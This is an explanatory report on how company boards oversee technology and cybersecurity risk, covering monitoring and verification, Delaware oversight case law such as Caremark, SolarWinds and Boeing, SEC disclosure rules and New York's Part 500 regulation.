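# Board oversight of technology and cybersecurity risk, and how boards check that monitoring works

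## Boards, technology risk and monitoring: the basic terms

A board of directors, usually about ten people in a large company, holds final authority over the company and answers to its shareholders. Directors meet a few times a year and learn nearly everything they know about the company from the managers they oversee. They still have to judge whether anyone would notice if the company's computer systems failed badly.

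The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) reviewed the shareholder filings of 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US listed companies, and found that boards met an average of 7.1 times a year, with a median of six. Ten years earlier the average was 8.1. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* gives a range from two meetings a year to nearly thirty, with extra meetings often following a merger, an investigation or the sudden departure of a chief executive. A board that meets six times a year has about two months between meetings. Directors can talk in between, and Delaware law lets them meet by phone or act by unanimous written consent, but someone first has to tell them about an issue that needs discussion.

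### Who answers to whom

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so the usual reference for a board's powers is the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. Under this section, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's founding charter provides otherwise. Directors normally act by majority vote at a meeting, so a single director, even the chair, has no general power to give orders.

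A board can delegate a subject to a committee of one or more directors, which can then use the board's powers on that subject, except for a few reserved matters such as changing the bylaws. Most US listed companies have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors, meets about eight times a year in Spencer Stuart's sample. Committees for technology or cybersecurity are recent; Spencer Stuart found none 25 years ago.

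An independent director has no job at the company and no other tie to it close enough to sway their judgment. On the average S&P 500 board, 9.2 of the 10.7 directors are independent, and on 65% of boards the chief executive is the only director who is not. Independent directors are freer to challenge the chief executive, but on most boards the chief executive is the only member who sees the company's work every day. At 39% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive also chairs the board.

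Senior management means the chief executive and the other top executives, whom the law calls officers. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses them. In practice the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who picks most of the others. Shareholders have to consent to some major transactions and can amend the bylaws within limits, but their strongest hold on the board is over who sits on it: they elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove them, with or without a reason. (The main exception is a board with staggered terms, where shareholders normally need cause.)

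Shareholders cannot bypass the directors and run the company themselves. A law textbook on Open Casebook disputes the common belief that shareholders "own and run the business". Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which the owner of most of the shares tried to name the officers directly, and Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, refused to allow it. Such an owner can generally replace the board instead, and the new board can replace the chief executive. Authority therefore passes from shareholders to the board, then to management, then to staff. Information about the company's systems mostly travels in the opposite direction, and people at each level decide how much of it to pass on.

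### Overseeing and managing

*The Delaware Way*, the state's summary of its corporate law, describes the directors' duty to "manage or oversee the management" of the company. In all but small companies, they oversee the managers. Managing technology risk includes choosing the security software, deciding who is on call and fixing the server. The board approves how much risk the company will take, appoints the people who manage that risk, asks them for evidence and replaces them if the evidence is bad.

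The statute does not draw this line, and directors may cross it in a crisis. In ordinary times, one reason to respect it is that directors have limited time. Another is that if the board designs the monitoring itself, nobody above the designers can question the design.

Under the Delaware Code, directors are also "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or employees. Delaware courts do expect directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and attend to it (the oversight duty), but neither rule ensures that a report is true. Suppose a logging server stops in March, so the head of security doesn't see thieves take customer records and honestly tells the board that nothing happened that quarter. Directors who relied on that statement would probably be safe in court despite the theft.

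### Technology risk and cybersecurity risk

Technology risk is the chance of harm from a company's own systems when they fail, are attacked or behave in unintended ways. Cybersecurity risk is the part that comes from attacks. A bank that installs a faulty update and locks customers out of their accounts for a weekend has had a technology failure without an attacker. A thief who buys an employee's password and copies the customer database has carried out an attack, even though every system may have worked as designed. A tool that checks whether the servers are running would detect the bank's outage within minutes but would not detect the thief.

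Usage of these terms varies a lot. *Cybersecurity Risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, so the bank's bad update would count. NIST's separate entry, *cyber risk*, gives one definition about depending on digital resources at all and another about unauthorised access to a manufacturing system. European Union law for financial firms uses the term "ICT risk" (information and communication technology). The term covers any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of network and information systems that may compromise their security, according to *Chapter I*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the definitions.

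A board that receives a quarterly "cyber" report should find out what the term covers. If it covers only attacks, then outages and software faults may be another team's responsibility, or no team's, and may not be reported at all.

### Controls, monitors and verification

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a harmful event. For example, a fireguard prevents fires, a smoke alarm detects them and an extinguisher puts them out. A monitor is a control that detects harmful events. It can be a tool, a person or a procedure, and it should produce an alert when something goes wrong.

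For a smoke alarm to protect a family, somebody has to install it where smoke will reach it, keep it powered, test it now and then, and get up when it goes off. England has good figures on how often this works out. MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), from the ministry responsible for fire services, covers 26,180 dwelling fires that crews attended in the year to March 2026:

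| Smoke alarm | Share of dwelling fires |
| --- | --- |
| Present, operated and raised the alarm | 48% |
| Present but did not operate | 19% |
| Operated but did not raise the alarm | 10% |
| Absent | 23% |

About 38% of the homes that had an alarm got no useful warning. This figure probably makes smoke alarms look worse than they are, because fire crews never see the small fires that households put out after an early alarm, and in some of the recorded cases people noticed the fire by other means.

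In 49% of the cases in which an alarm did not operate, the smoke did not reach the detector. In another 17%, the fire was in an area that the system did not cover. Missing and defective batteries together explain only about 5%.

Auditors call this the difference between design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if people carried it out as written. A hall alarm separated from the kitchen by a closed door fails on design, even with a fresh battery. Operating effectiveness is whether the control did work over a stated period. A well-placed alarm with a flat battery fails on operation. The more common failure is not necessarily the one that hurts people. Among casualties in fires where the alarm did not operate, MHCLG attributes about 16% to missing or defective batteries and 9% to smoke that did not reach the detector.

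Verification means gathering evidence, independent of the monitor's own reports, that the monitor detects what it should. For example, the green light on a smoke alarm does not count, because it comes from the alarm itself. Pressing the test button is better, but Campus Safety's *Cut Your Risk of Dying in a Home Fire* (2024) reports a US National Fire Protection Association finding that 61% of households test their alarms less often than recommended. The button also shows only that the alarm has power and the horn sounds. Checking whether an alarm in the hall detects smoke from the kitchen requires producing smoke in the kitchen.

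PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard US auditors use to examine a listed company's financial controls, similarly ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest evidence: asking people about it, watching them operate it, inspecting the documents it produces, and independently performing it again. Asking alone does not provide sufficient evidence that a control is effective. This is a problem for boards because directors spend most of their meetings asking people questions.

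### From event to repair

A monitor is only one part of the seven-step chain that has to work before a board can act. The steps are shown here for a theft of customer records.

| Step | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Something harmful occurs | An intruder copies the customer database |
| Sensor | A device or person registers a trace of it | A server logs an unusually large download |
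| Alert | The trace produces a signal for somebody to look at | Software flags the log entry to the security team |
| Triage | Somebody decides whether the signal is real and how serious it is | An analyst rules out a routine backup |
| Escalation | Staff pass the problem up to someone with authority to act | The analyst calls the head of security, who calls the chief executive |
| Board | Directors learn of it and decide what to require | The audit committee meets that evening |
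| Repair | Staff fix the fault, and the monitoring too if it was slow | Engineers cut off the intruder and lower the threshold for the flag |

Most alerts should stop at triage because they turn out to be harmless. A serious event, though, has to get through every step from sensor to board, and a failure at any step can stop it. Suppose there are five steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the rest. Then only about 77% of serious events (0.95⁵) reach the directors, even though the manager responsible for each step can truthfully report a 95% success rate. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent (a team too short of staff to triage properly will probably escalate badly as well). Even so, the chain as a whole can have a poor success rate when every step in it has a good one.

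The English fire data show breaks at different points along such a chain. In 19% of fires, an alarm was present but did not go off. A better detector would not have helped in another 10%, where the alarm went off but the warning still failed, in some cases because nobody was in earshot or the occupants did not respond.

### What a report of "no incidents" means

A board may receive a report of "no incidents" because the company is safe, or because a monitor stopped working or information was lost elsewhere on its way to the board. The board cannot tell which from the report alone.

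Suppose that a serious event has a 10% chance of happening in any quarter. A monitor's miss rate is the share of events it fails to detect. If a working monitor has a miss rate of 10%, a clean report from it lowers the chance that a serious event happened from 10% to about 1% (0.01 divided by 0.91). A dead monitor misses everything, so a clean report from it leaves the chance at 10%.

Directors cannot tell from a clean report whether their monitor is working or dead. A clean report is, if anything, slight evidence that it is dead, because a dead monitor produces clean reports more reliably than a working one. Directors who initially see a 20% chance that the monitor is dead would raise that to about 22% after one clean quarter and about 35% after eight in a row. The last figure assumes they are right about the 10%. If they are unsure of it, a long run of clean reports is also some evidence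 that the company is safer than they thought, and they cannot tell from the reports alone how much weight to give each explanation. Verification can settle this because it shows whether the monitor detects anything.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors of financial controls judge the severity of a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, and by how large the error could be. Severity does not depend on whether an error has actually occurred. A board that took the same view of technology would treat an untested monitor as a problem even in a year when nothing went wrong.

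A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can carry out fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems, according to *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) from the ESRB, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. A developer's directors face the same problem as other directors, because they depend on staff and monitors to learn what the models have done. A voluntary accord that six technology leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for a board committee, internal controls and external audit.

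## The duty of directors to oversee risk under Delaware law

Most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Albertsons v. Kroger trial wraps in Delaware, case remains far from over* (2026). Delaware law governs what their directors owe the company, even if its headquarters are in another state. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, a single judge decides cases without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

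In Delaware, directors' duty to monitor risk comes from court decisions rather than a statute. Shareholders usually brought these cases after something had gone badly wrong, so the decisions cover when directors are liable for a disaster in much more detail than how they might prevent one.

### How the duty began

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves and paying reasonable attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit. The oversight duty is usually named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery ruling about a health-care company. Under this ruling, directors can owe damages for wrongdoing they didn't know about if they never tried to set up a way to detect it. The ruling set a high standard for liability, requiring a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

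In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* rule, under which directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The suit, which concerned a bank's deficient programme against money laundering, failed. The law professor Arlen (2025) explains in *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity* that the duty in its original form required little more than having some programme and looking at it occasionally.

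*Stone* also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty. This matters because Delaware lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even grossly negligent ones, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. These clauses are ubiquitous, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), usually known as *SolarWinds*. A shareholder who wants directors to pay for poor oversight therefore has to show bad faith.

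In a 2006 case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court described three kinds of bad faith: acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and intentionally failing to act despite a known duty to do so. All three require intent. A director who receives a security report, doesn't understand it and forgets to ask about it has been careless, and the exculpation clause protects her. If she knows she has a duty to ask and decides not to, she has acted in bad faith.

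### Who can sue, and with what evidence

When poor oversight damages a company, the legal claim belongs to the company. Because the board controls the company's lawsuits, the directors would have to decide whether the company should sue them. Delaware addresses this conflict through the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

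A shareholder must first ask the board to bring the case, or show that asking would be pointless ("demand futility"). In an oversight case, showing futility usually means showing that at least half of the current directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. The shareholder must show this with specific facts in the complaint, before any trial. Most of the rulings below decide only whether a suit meets this requirement. The judge assumes that the shareholder's specific allegations are true, so these rulings don't establish what happened.

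Shareholders often collect those facts under section 220 of the Delaware Code, which lets them inspect company records. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally obtain formal documents, such as minutes and board materials, but must meet a much harder test to get anything else, such as managers' emails. Minutes may be enough to show that a board never discussed a subject, but they are much less useful for showing that a warning reached a director informally.

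### Ice cream and aircraft

The duty became more demanding with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had not tried to set up any system for hearing about food safety, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A Chancery judge dismissed the claims against the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the claims proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that depended on selling ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

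In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring airplane safety, even after the second crash, and the court let the suit proceed. Under a settlement with the directors, Boeing received $237.5 million and adopted governance reforms, including a board committee for aerospace safety.

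Delaware courts have not defined mission-critical risk. Arlen concludes from the cases that it covers violations of law that could damage a company's revenue for years because customers would leave, a regulator could stop sales, or (less often) the company could lose a vital means of production. She also finds that judges look at how large the harm could be and pay little attention to how likely it is. If she is right, a board can't excuse itself from monitoring such a risk by calling it remote.

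A shareholder whose claim survives dismissal still has to prove the facts. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reported that the claim against Blue Bell was the first oversight claim to reach trial, in February 2026. By then the outbreak was more than a decade old, and the case had continued despite a $60 million settlement of a related suit in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025).

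According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026), Blue Bell's former chief executive testified that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly. The judge, Nathan Cook, pressed witnesses on what they knew about the danger, when they knew it and what they did. He seemed to focus on complaints the US Army had made about sanitation before the outbreak, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

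The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although testimony about how they heard of problems had surprised the court. There appears to be no published decision yet. Until there is one, *Marchand* is good evidence of what a shareholder must allege, but not of what they can prove.

### Why the cybersecurity suits failed

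As of Arlen's article in mid-2025, every oversight suit over weak cybersecurity had failed. One of them, decided in 2021, followed a data breach at the hotel group Marriott. The judge accepted that cybersecurity increasingly calls for the board's attention, but wrote that Marriott "was the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator." Its board and audit committee had received regular updates and responded to problems, and the shareholder could not show that the directors had knowingly let the company break any law.

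*SolarWinds* is a harder case because the board did much less. The company sold Orion, software that businesses and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. According to the complaint, Russian hackers hid malicious code in Orion updates that customers then installed. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020 and estimated it had affected up to 18,000 customers. Its shares fell almost 40%.

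SolarWinds had listed its shares in October 2018, and two board committees had responsibility for cybersecurity. Executives briefed the nominating and governance committee on the subject in February 2019. The committee's plans included another discussion the following January, which never took place. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity once between October 2018 and the discovery of the attack, and neither committee reported to it on the subject. (The defendants later produced minutes of an audit committee discussion in April 2020, but the judge said they would not have changed the result.)

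The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored red flags. The judge, Sam Glasscock, went through them:

| Alleged red flag | Why it failed |
| --- | --- |
| The committee's briefing in February 2019 | It described a general threat, and the complaint identified nothing in it that required the board to act. Holding the briefing was itself oversight. |
| A security strategist's presentation in 2017, and his resignation email complaining that the company had not made the changes he wanted | The presentation went to technology and marketing executives and the email to the head of marketing, before the share listing. The complaint did not allege that the board knew of either. |
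| The password "solarwinds123", in place from as early as 2017 until November 2019 | An outsider reported it to the IT team. The complaint did not allege that anyone told the board. |

People inside the company knew about the strategist's complaints and, eventually, the password. If neither reached the board, escalation failed, and this failure protected the directors because they could not consciously ignore something nobody had told them. To overcome that protection, a shareholder has to show that the directors deliberately left themselves without a way to hear bad news.

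The shareholders made this argument too, and Glasscock thought it the stronger one. He accepted that the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight and that 26 months without a report should have concerned a prudent director. But he found that a reporting system existed, even if a poor one, because both committees were responsible in writing for cybersecurity, neither was a sham, and one had held a briefing and a discussion. The directors' failure to demand more was at most a breach of the duty of care, and SolarWinds's charter shielded them from liability for such breaches. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

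### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Another reason Glasscock dismissed the suit was that SolarWinds had not broken any law on how to protect its systems. The shareholders cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, but it dealt with what companies disclose. They also cited a New York Stock Exchange guide, but did not allege that it was binding. How much to spend on keeping criminals out was therefore a business decision, which Delaware judges rarely second-guess.

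Glasscock left open whether directors could ever be liable for failing to oversee a pure business risk. He could imagine liability in an extreme case, but no Delaware court had yet imposed it.

Arlen explains why a violation of law matters so much. A shareholder has to show that proper oversight would have prevented the harm. Directors who discover an illegal problem must stop it, so the shareholder only has to show that proper oversight would have revealed it. But directors who discover a lawful but risky problem might reasonably decide to accept it. For example, a board that learned that better network security would cost $20 million could have declined to buy it, and the hackers would still have got in.

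Directors are most exposed to liability when they knowingly cause the company to break the law, because Delaware law does not accept profit as a defense. Shareholders call a claim of this kind a *Massey* claim, after a 2011 case about a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine-safety laws. The shareholder still has to identify a law that the company broke.

A ruling of 30 October 2026 shows how strictly the court applies this. Illumina, a biotechnology company, had completed a merger while an order against it from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was in force. The Commission fined it about €432 million, and holding the acquired business separately until its sale cost $3.09 billion. Despite these costs, Illumina had broken no valid EU law in the Delaware judge's view, because the EU's highest court later held that the Commission had no jurisdiction. The directors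 had also taken extensive legal advice and believed that the order did not bind them, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026), so even a mistaken view of the law did not necessarily mean they had acted in bad faith.

### Boeing's second case

In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Factory workers had removed its four bolts for a repair and had not put them back. Shareholders sued again. The board now had a safety committee and discussed safety at every meeting, so this time shareholders could not say that it had no way of hearing about the subject. They argued instead that the reports to the board were themselves red flags, and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to them.

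Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August. She had also written the 2021 ruling that let the first Boeing case proceed. Under her test, information is a red flag only if it shows that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and shows this so clearly that ignoring it implies the directors consciously disregarded their duty. The directors must have seen the information, and it must point to misconduct similar to what later caused the damage.

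Most of the 95 pages clearly failed this test. Reports about inexperienced staff and late parts described business risks. Reports about debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts and retaliation against staff who certify aircraft were more serious, but the shareholders did not allege that any of these problems had contributed to the accident. Zurn called such items "yellow flags". Reports about general risks may even be evidence that a reporting system works.

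The reports about "stamping" are harder to dismiss. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step, and incorrect stamping was a lasting problem. In 2023, management reported that the violation rate had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn read this as an ongoing risk that management was working on, with no sign that the board needed to step in. A safety engineer might well have read two years of failed fixes as such a sign, but the law does not make the directors liable for disagreeing if they did so honestly.

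The problem most closely tied to the accident was missing records. The crew that removed the door plug's bolts did not record doing so, although aviation rules require it. The board's reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned investigation letters and formal notices from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A later plea agreement described numerous FAA actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. But the board's reports were vaguest on this subject, the most important one, and that helped the directors in court. The shareholders did not allege that the directors had known what the notices were about, and Zurn refused to infer in hindsight that they had.

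Zurn answered the 95 pages as a whole by saying that the shareholders were turning good practice into evidence of disloyalty. The oversight duty exists to make boards seek out information about compliance. If every report of a problem could later support a claim, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports, and those who knew least would be safest from liability. This argues convincingly against treating the number of reports as evidence of bad faith. It doesn't follow that many reports are evidence of good oversight, since a serious warning is easier to miss among hundreds of minor ones.

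Oversight claims remain possible despite the ruling. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims against leaders of Teligent, a drug maker, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Still, the legal standard seems unlikely to become easier to meet soon. Zurn had joined the Delaware Supreme Court by the time she decided the second Boeing case, and Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* notes that other states are trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors.

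### Could misleading customers create liability?

The cybersecurity suits failed because weak security is usually legal in the US. Arlen proposes that shareholders sue over lies to customers about security instead, since federal fraud statutes, consumer-protection law and various state laws prohibit such lies. SolarWinds, for example, published a statement that it followed a well-known security framework from NIST, while its own audits allegedly showed that it largely did not. Arlen thinks the shareholders would probably have won if they had sued over this statement.

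Her argument has four conditions. The company must have unlawfully misled its customers about its security. The lie must have been a mission-critical risk, which she thinks it often is for a company whose customers would leave if they found out. The directors must have knowingly neglected their duty to oversee such statements. The statements must have caused the company's loss.

For the companies she has in mind, directors would have a duty to set up a system for checking that public statements about security are accurate, and to make a committee responsible for it. They would also have to oversee the investigation of suspected violations and require management to report any gap between the statements and the facts.

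The first condition is less certain than it looks for SolarWinds. The SEC sued the company over the statement, and a federal judge let that part of the case proceed in 2024. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, so no trial decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Shareholders could still use the internal audits to allege fraud, but they would have to make the case themselves.

The third condition is decisive, and whether it is met depends on how narrowly a judge defines the risk. If the risk is "cybersecurity", the claim fails as before, because SolarWinds had two committees for it. Arlen's argument therefore requires the narrower definition, "false statements to customers about cybersecurity". The board may have had no reporting system for that risk, which would make its position similar to that of Blue Bell's board.

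Glasscock's reading of *Marchand* counts against Arlen's argument. In his view, a shareholder who shows that a board had no controls for one kind of risk must also show that the directors left that gap in bad faith. He did say that this matters most for risks outside the law's requirements, and Arlen's risk is a legal one. But Zurn, too, holds that directors who try to run a reasonable reporting system have met their basic duty. A director who had never thought of the security statement as a separate risk could probably say honestly that she had tried to run such a system. Arlen's prediction that the suit would have succeeded therefore seems too confident, although her version of the claim is clearly stronger than the one that failed.

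Causation would also limit what the shareholders could recover for the company. A board that discovered the false statement would have had to stop it, but could have done so by deleting a web page. That would have left the security weak, and the hackers might still have got in. The company could then recover only the losses caused by the false statement, such as fines for fraud and the business of customers who left because SolarWinds had misled them. Separating those customers from the ones who left because of the hack would be difficult.

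If a court accepted Arlen's theory, boards would have a legal reason to compare the company's security claims with what its systems do. Some boards would respond by improving the systems, and others might have the company claim less about its security.

### Officers

Managers usually learn of a problem long before directors do. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The defendant, the company's former head of human resources, had allegedly committed sexual harassment himself and deliberately failed to stop other harassment he knew about. By the same logic, a head of security who knowingly hid a broken monitoring system could be liable.

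Shareholders will find it hard to enforce this duty because the company owns the claim against the officer, and the board decides whether to bring it unless the directors are too compromised to judge. In the second Boeing case, the shareholders sued 13 officers alongside the directors. Once Zurn had found that the directors did not face a substantial likelihood of liability, the claims against the officers were dismissed too, because an impartial board could decide whether to pursue them. The officers who know most about a monitoring failure therefore answer mainly to the board, which can act only once it learns of the failure.

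### What the courts do not ask

Good faith depends on what directors knew and intended, so a judge can decide it without learning whether the company's monitors worked, what their miss rate was or whether anyone had ever tested them. There are good reasons for this restraint. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, a Delaware judge wrote that it is "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight" to tell whether directors evaluated a risk properly. A judge who already knows about a disaster when learning of the warnings will tend to find them obvious.

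Because of this restraint, directors can satisfy the duty with a system that detects nothing. According to the complaint in *SolarWinds*, the hackers may have been inside the environment where the company builds Orion as early as January 2019. In February, executives told the committee that SolarWinds had so far been only a "target of opportunity". If the hackers were already inside by then, this assurance was out of date when the directors heard it. The company did not discover the attack until December 2020. The court counted the briefing in the directors' favour because it showed that the committee was attending to the risk. The legal test did not require anyone on the committee to ask whether the company's monitoring could have detected an intruder.

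## What cybersecurity rules require of boards

Delaware's oversight duty covers every kind of risk, but courts apply it mostly after something has gone wrong. Cybersecurity rules apply every year, even if no one has attacked the company. Some require companies to tell investors how the board oversees security. Others require directors to approve the company's defences, take training or state that its controls work. Few require anyone to show that the company's monitoring would detect an attack.

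### What US companies tell investors

Companies listed in the US must follow two cybersecurity disclosure rules that the SEC (2023) adopted. One of them, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies report besides their accounts, covers the annual report. The company must describe its processes, "if any", for handling material cybersecurity risks. A risk is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The company must also describe the board's oversight of these risks, name any committee responsible and explain how directors learn about the risks.

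The words "if any" mean that Item 106 does not require a company to have a process for managing cybersecurity risk. If a company reports a serious cybersecurity risk but describes no process for managing it, the SEC expects investors to draw their own conclusions.

The original proposal would have made companies report how often the board discusses cybersecurity, but the final rule leaves this out. Had Item 106 applied to SolarWinds in 2020, the company could have named the two committees responsible for cybersecurity without mentioning that the full board had not discussed the subject for two years. (It could not have claimed that the committees kept the board informed, because that would have been false.)

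The SEC also declined to require companies to disclose independent assessments and audits. Investors learn whether a company uses outside assessors or auditors, but not what they found. Some commenters wanted companies to publish measurements of their risk, but the SEC replied that nobody had identified a measurement suitable for all companies.

The other rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days and describe its nature, scope, timing and impact. The US Attorney General can delay the report if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The rule also covers incidents on a supplier's systems, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting by moving its data to a cloud provider. It can also cover accidents, such as a mistake that exposes customer data.

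The four-day reporting period starts when the company decides that an incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. If the company's monitoring misses an intruder for two years, no reporting deadline applies during that time.

The SEC had also proposed that companies disclose any cybersecurity expertise on the board. Supporters said shareholders needed this information to vote on directors. Opponents replied that directors oversee many technical risks without being specialists, and that there were too few cybersecurity experts for every board to have one. Some feared hackers would target directors whom companies named as experts. The SEC dropped the proposal because it is mostly managers who design and run security, and directors with broad experience often oversee them effectively.

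This reasoning is convincing for decisions about budgets and priorities, but less so when a manager tells the board that the company's monitoring works, because directors need to know enough to ask how it was tested. A director does not have to be an expert to ask that, but the rule does not ensure that any director can.

Neither rule appears to have changed by late November 2026, although both are under pressure. JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying Item 106 so that it does not risk "shaming or indirectly compelling" companies. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K but lists no proposals on cybersecurity. According to Mintz's *SEC Proposes Executive And Director Compensation Disclosure Reform*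 (2026), SEC staff are still preparing recommendations on the regulation's business, risk and governance requirements, which presumably include Item 106.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

In October 2023, before these rules applied, the SEC used older laws to sue SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, but not its directors. The SEC accused the company of misleading investors about its security and of lacking adequate controls.

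The SEC's claim about controls was more ambitious. Federal law requires listed companies to keep internal accounting controls, including controls that limit access to their assets. The SEC argued that these assets included SolarWinds's software and networks, and that poor passwords and loose access rights therefore broke the law. In July 2024, federal judge Paul Engelmayer rejected this argument because the law concerns financial accounting. If he had accepted it, the SEC could have penalised listed companies for bad security even when they had said nothing false about it.

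The SEC also argued that SolarWinds's procedures for deciding what to disclose were deficient. Staff had rated two earlier incidents involving Orion too low, so the incidents did not reach the executives who would have considered disclosing them. Engelmayer found that the company had a system for escalating incidents and that errors in using it, which auditors would call failures of operation, did not show that the system was inadequately designed.

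The fraud claim about the security statement survived until November 2025, when the SEC dropped the whole case, including the claims against Brown. The dismissal bars the SEC from suing again over the same claims. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

Companies and their officers can therefore still face fraud suits for misleading investors about security. But the SEC's attempt to establish a broader duty to have good security failed the first time a court considered it. Engelmayer's ruling does not bind other courts, so a future commission could try again.

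### Certifying compliance in New York

New York State regulates the security of financial companies directly. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) licenses banks, insurers and other financial firms, which must follow its cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500. NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) gives the board, or an appropriate committee, four specific duties:

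- understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary;
- require management to develop and maintain a security programme;
- regularly receive and review management's reports;
- confirm that management has allocated enough resources.

The chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security programme, must report to the board in writing at least once a year on the programme's overall effectiveness and any plans to fix material inadequacies. The CISO must also promptly tell the board or senior officers about significant events. These duties are much more specific than the Delaware standard. A board that went 26 months without a report on cybersecurity could survive a Delaware suit, but a New York bank in the same position would violate the regulation.

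Part 500 also requires a penetration test at least once a year, in which a qualified tester tries to break into the company's systems from both outside and inside. Before the 2023 amendment, a company could skip this test if it had effective continuous monitoring, but NYDFS removed that option. Still, a penetration test can show that an intruder could get in without showing whether the security team would notice.

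The largest firms must also arrange independent audits of their security programmes. These firms have at least $20 million in annual revenue, counting all of their own business and the New York business of certain affiliates. They also have either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in annual revenue, counting those affiliates worldwide. NYDFS originally proposed annual audits by external auditors, which the financial trade groups SIFMA and BPI opposed in *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2023). The final text lets companies set the timing of audits according to their own risk assessments and use internal auditors. Internal auditors must be free to make decisions without influence from the company's owners, managers or employees, which is a demanding standard because they are employees themselves.

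By 15 April each year, every firm must file either a certification that it materially complied with Part 500 in the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not, according to BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?*. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO, rather than the directors, sign the filing, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance Resource Center*. The firm must base a certification on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, and must keep them for five years.

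Before 2023, firms had no proper form for acknowledging that they had missed requirements. Now they can file an acknowledgment that identifies those requirements and gives a timetable for meeting them.

A case against the cruise company Carnival shows that a certification can be false. Carnival was licensed to sell insurance in New York, so it had to follow Part 500. Between 2019 and 2021, it suffered four cybersecurity incidents, including two ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. NYDFS found that Carnival had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), had reported the first incident late and had not trained its staff adequately. Yet Carnival had certified its compliance for 2018, 2019 and 2020. In 2022, it agreed to pay $5 million and gave up its insurance licences.

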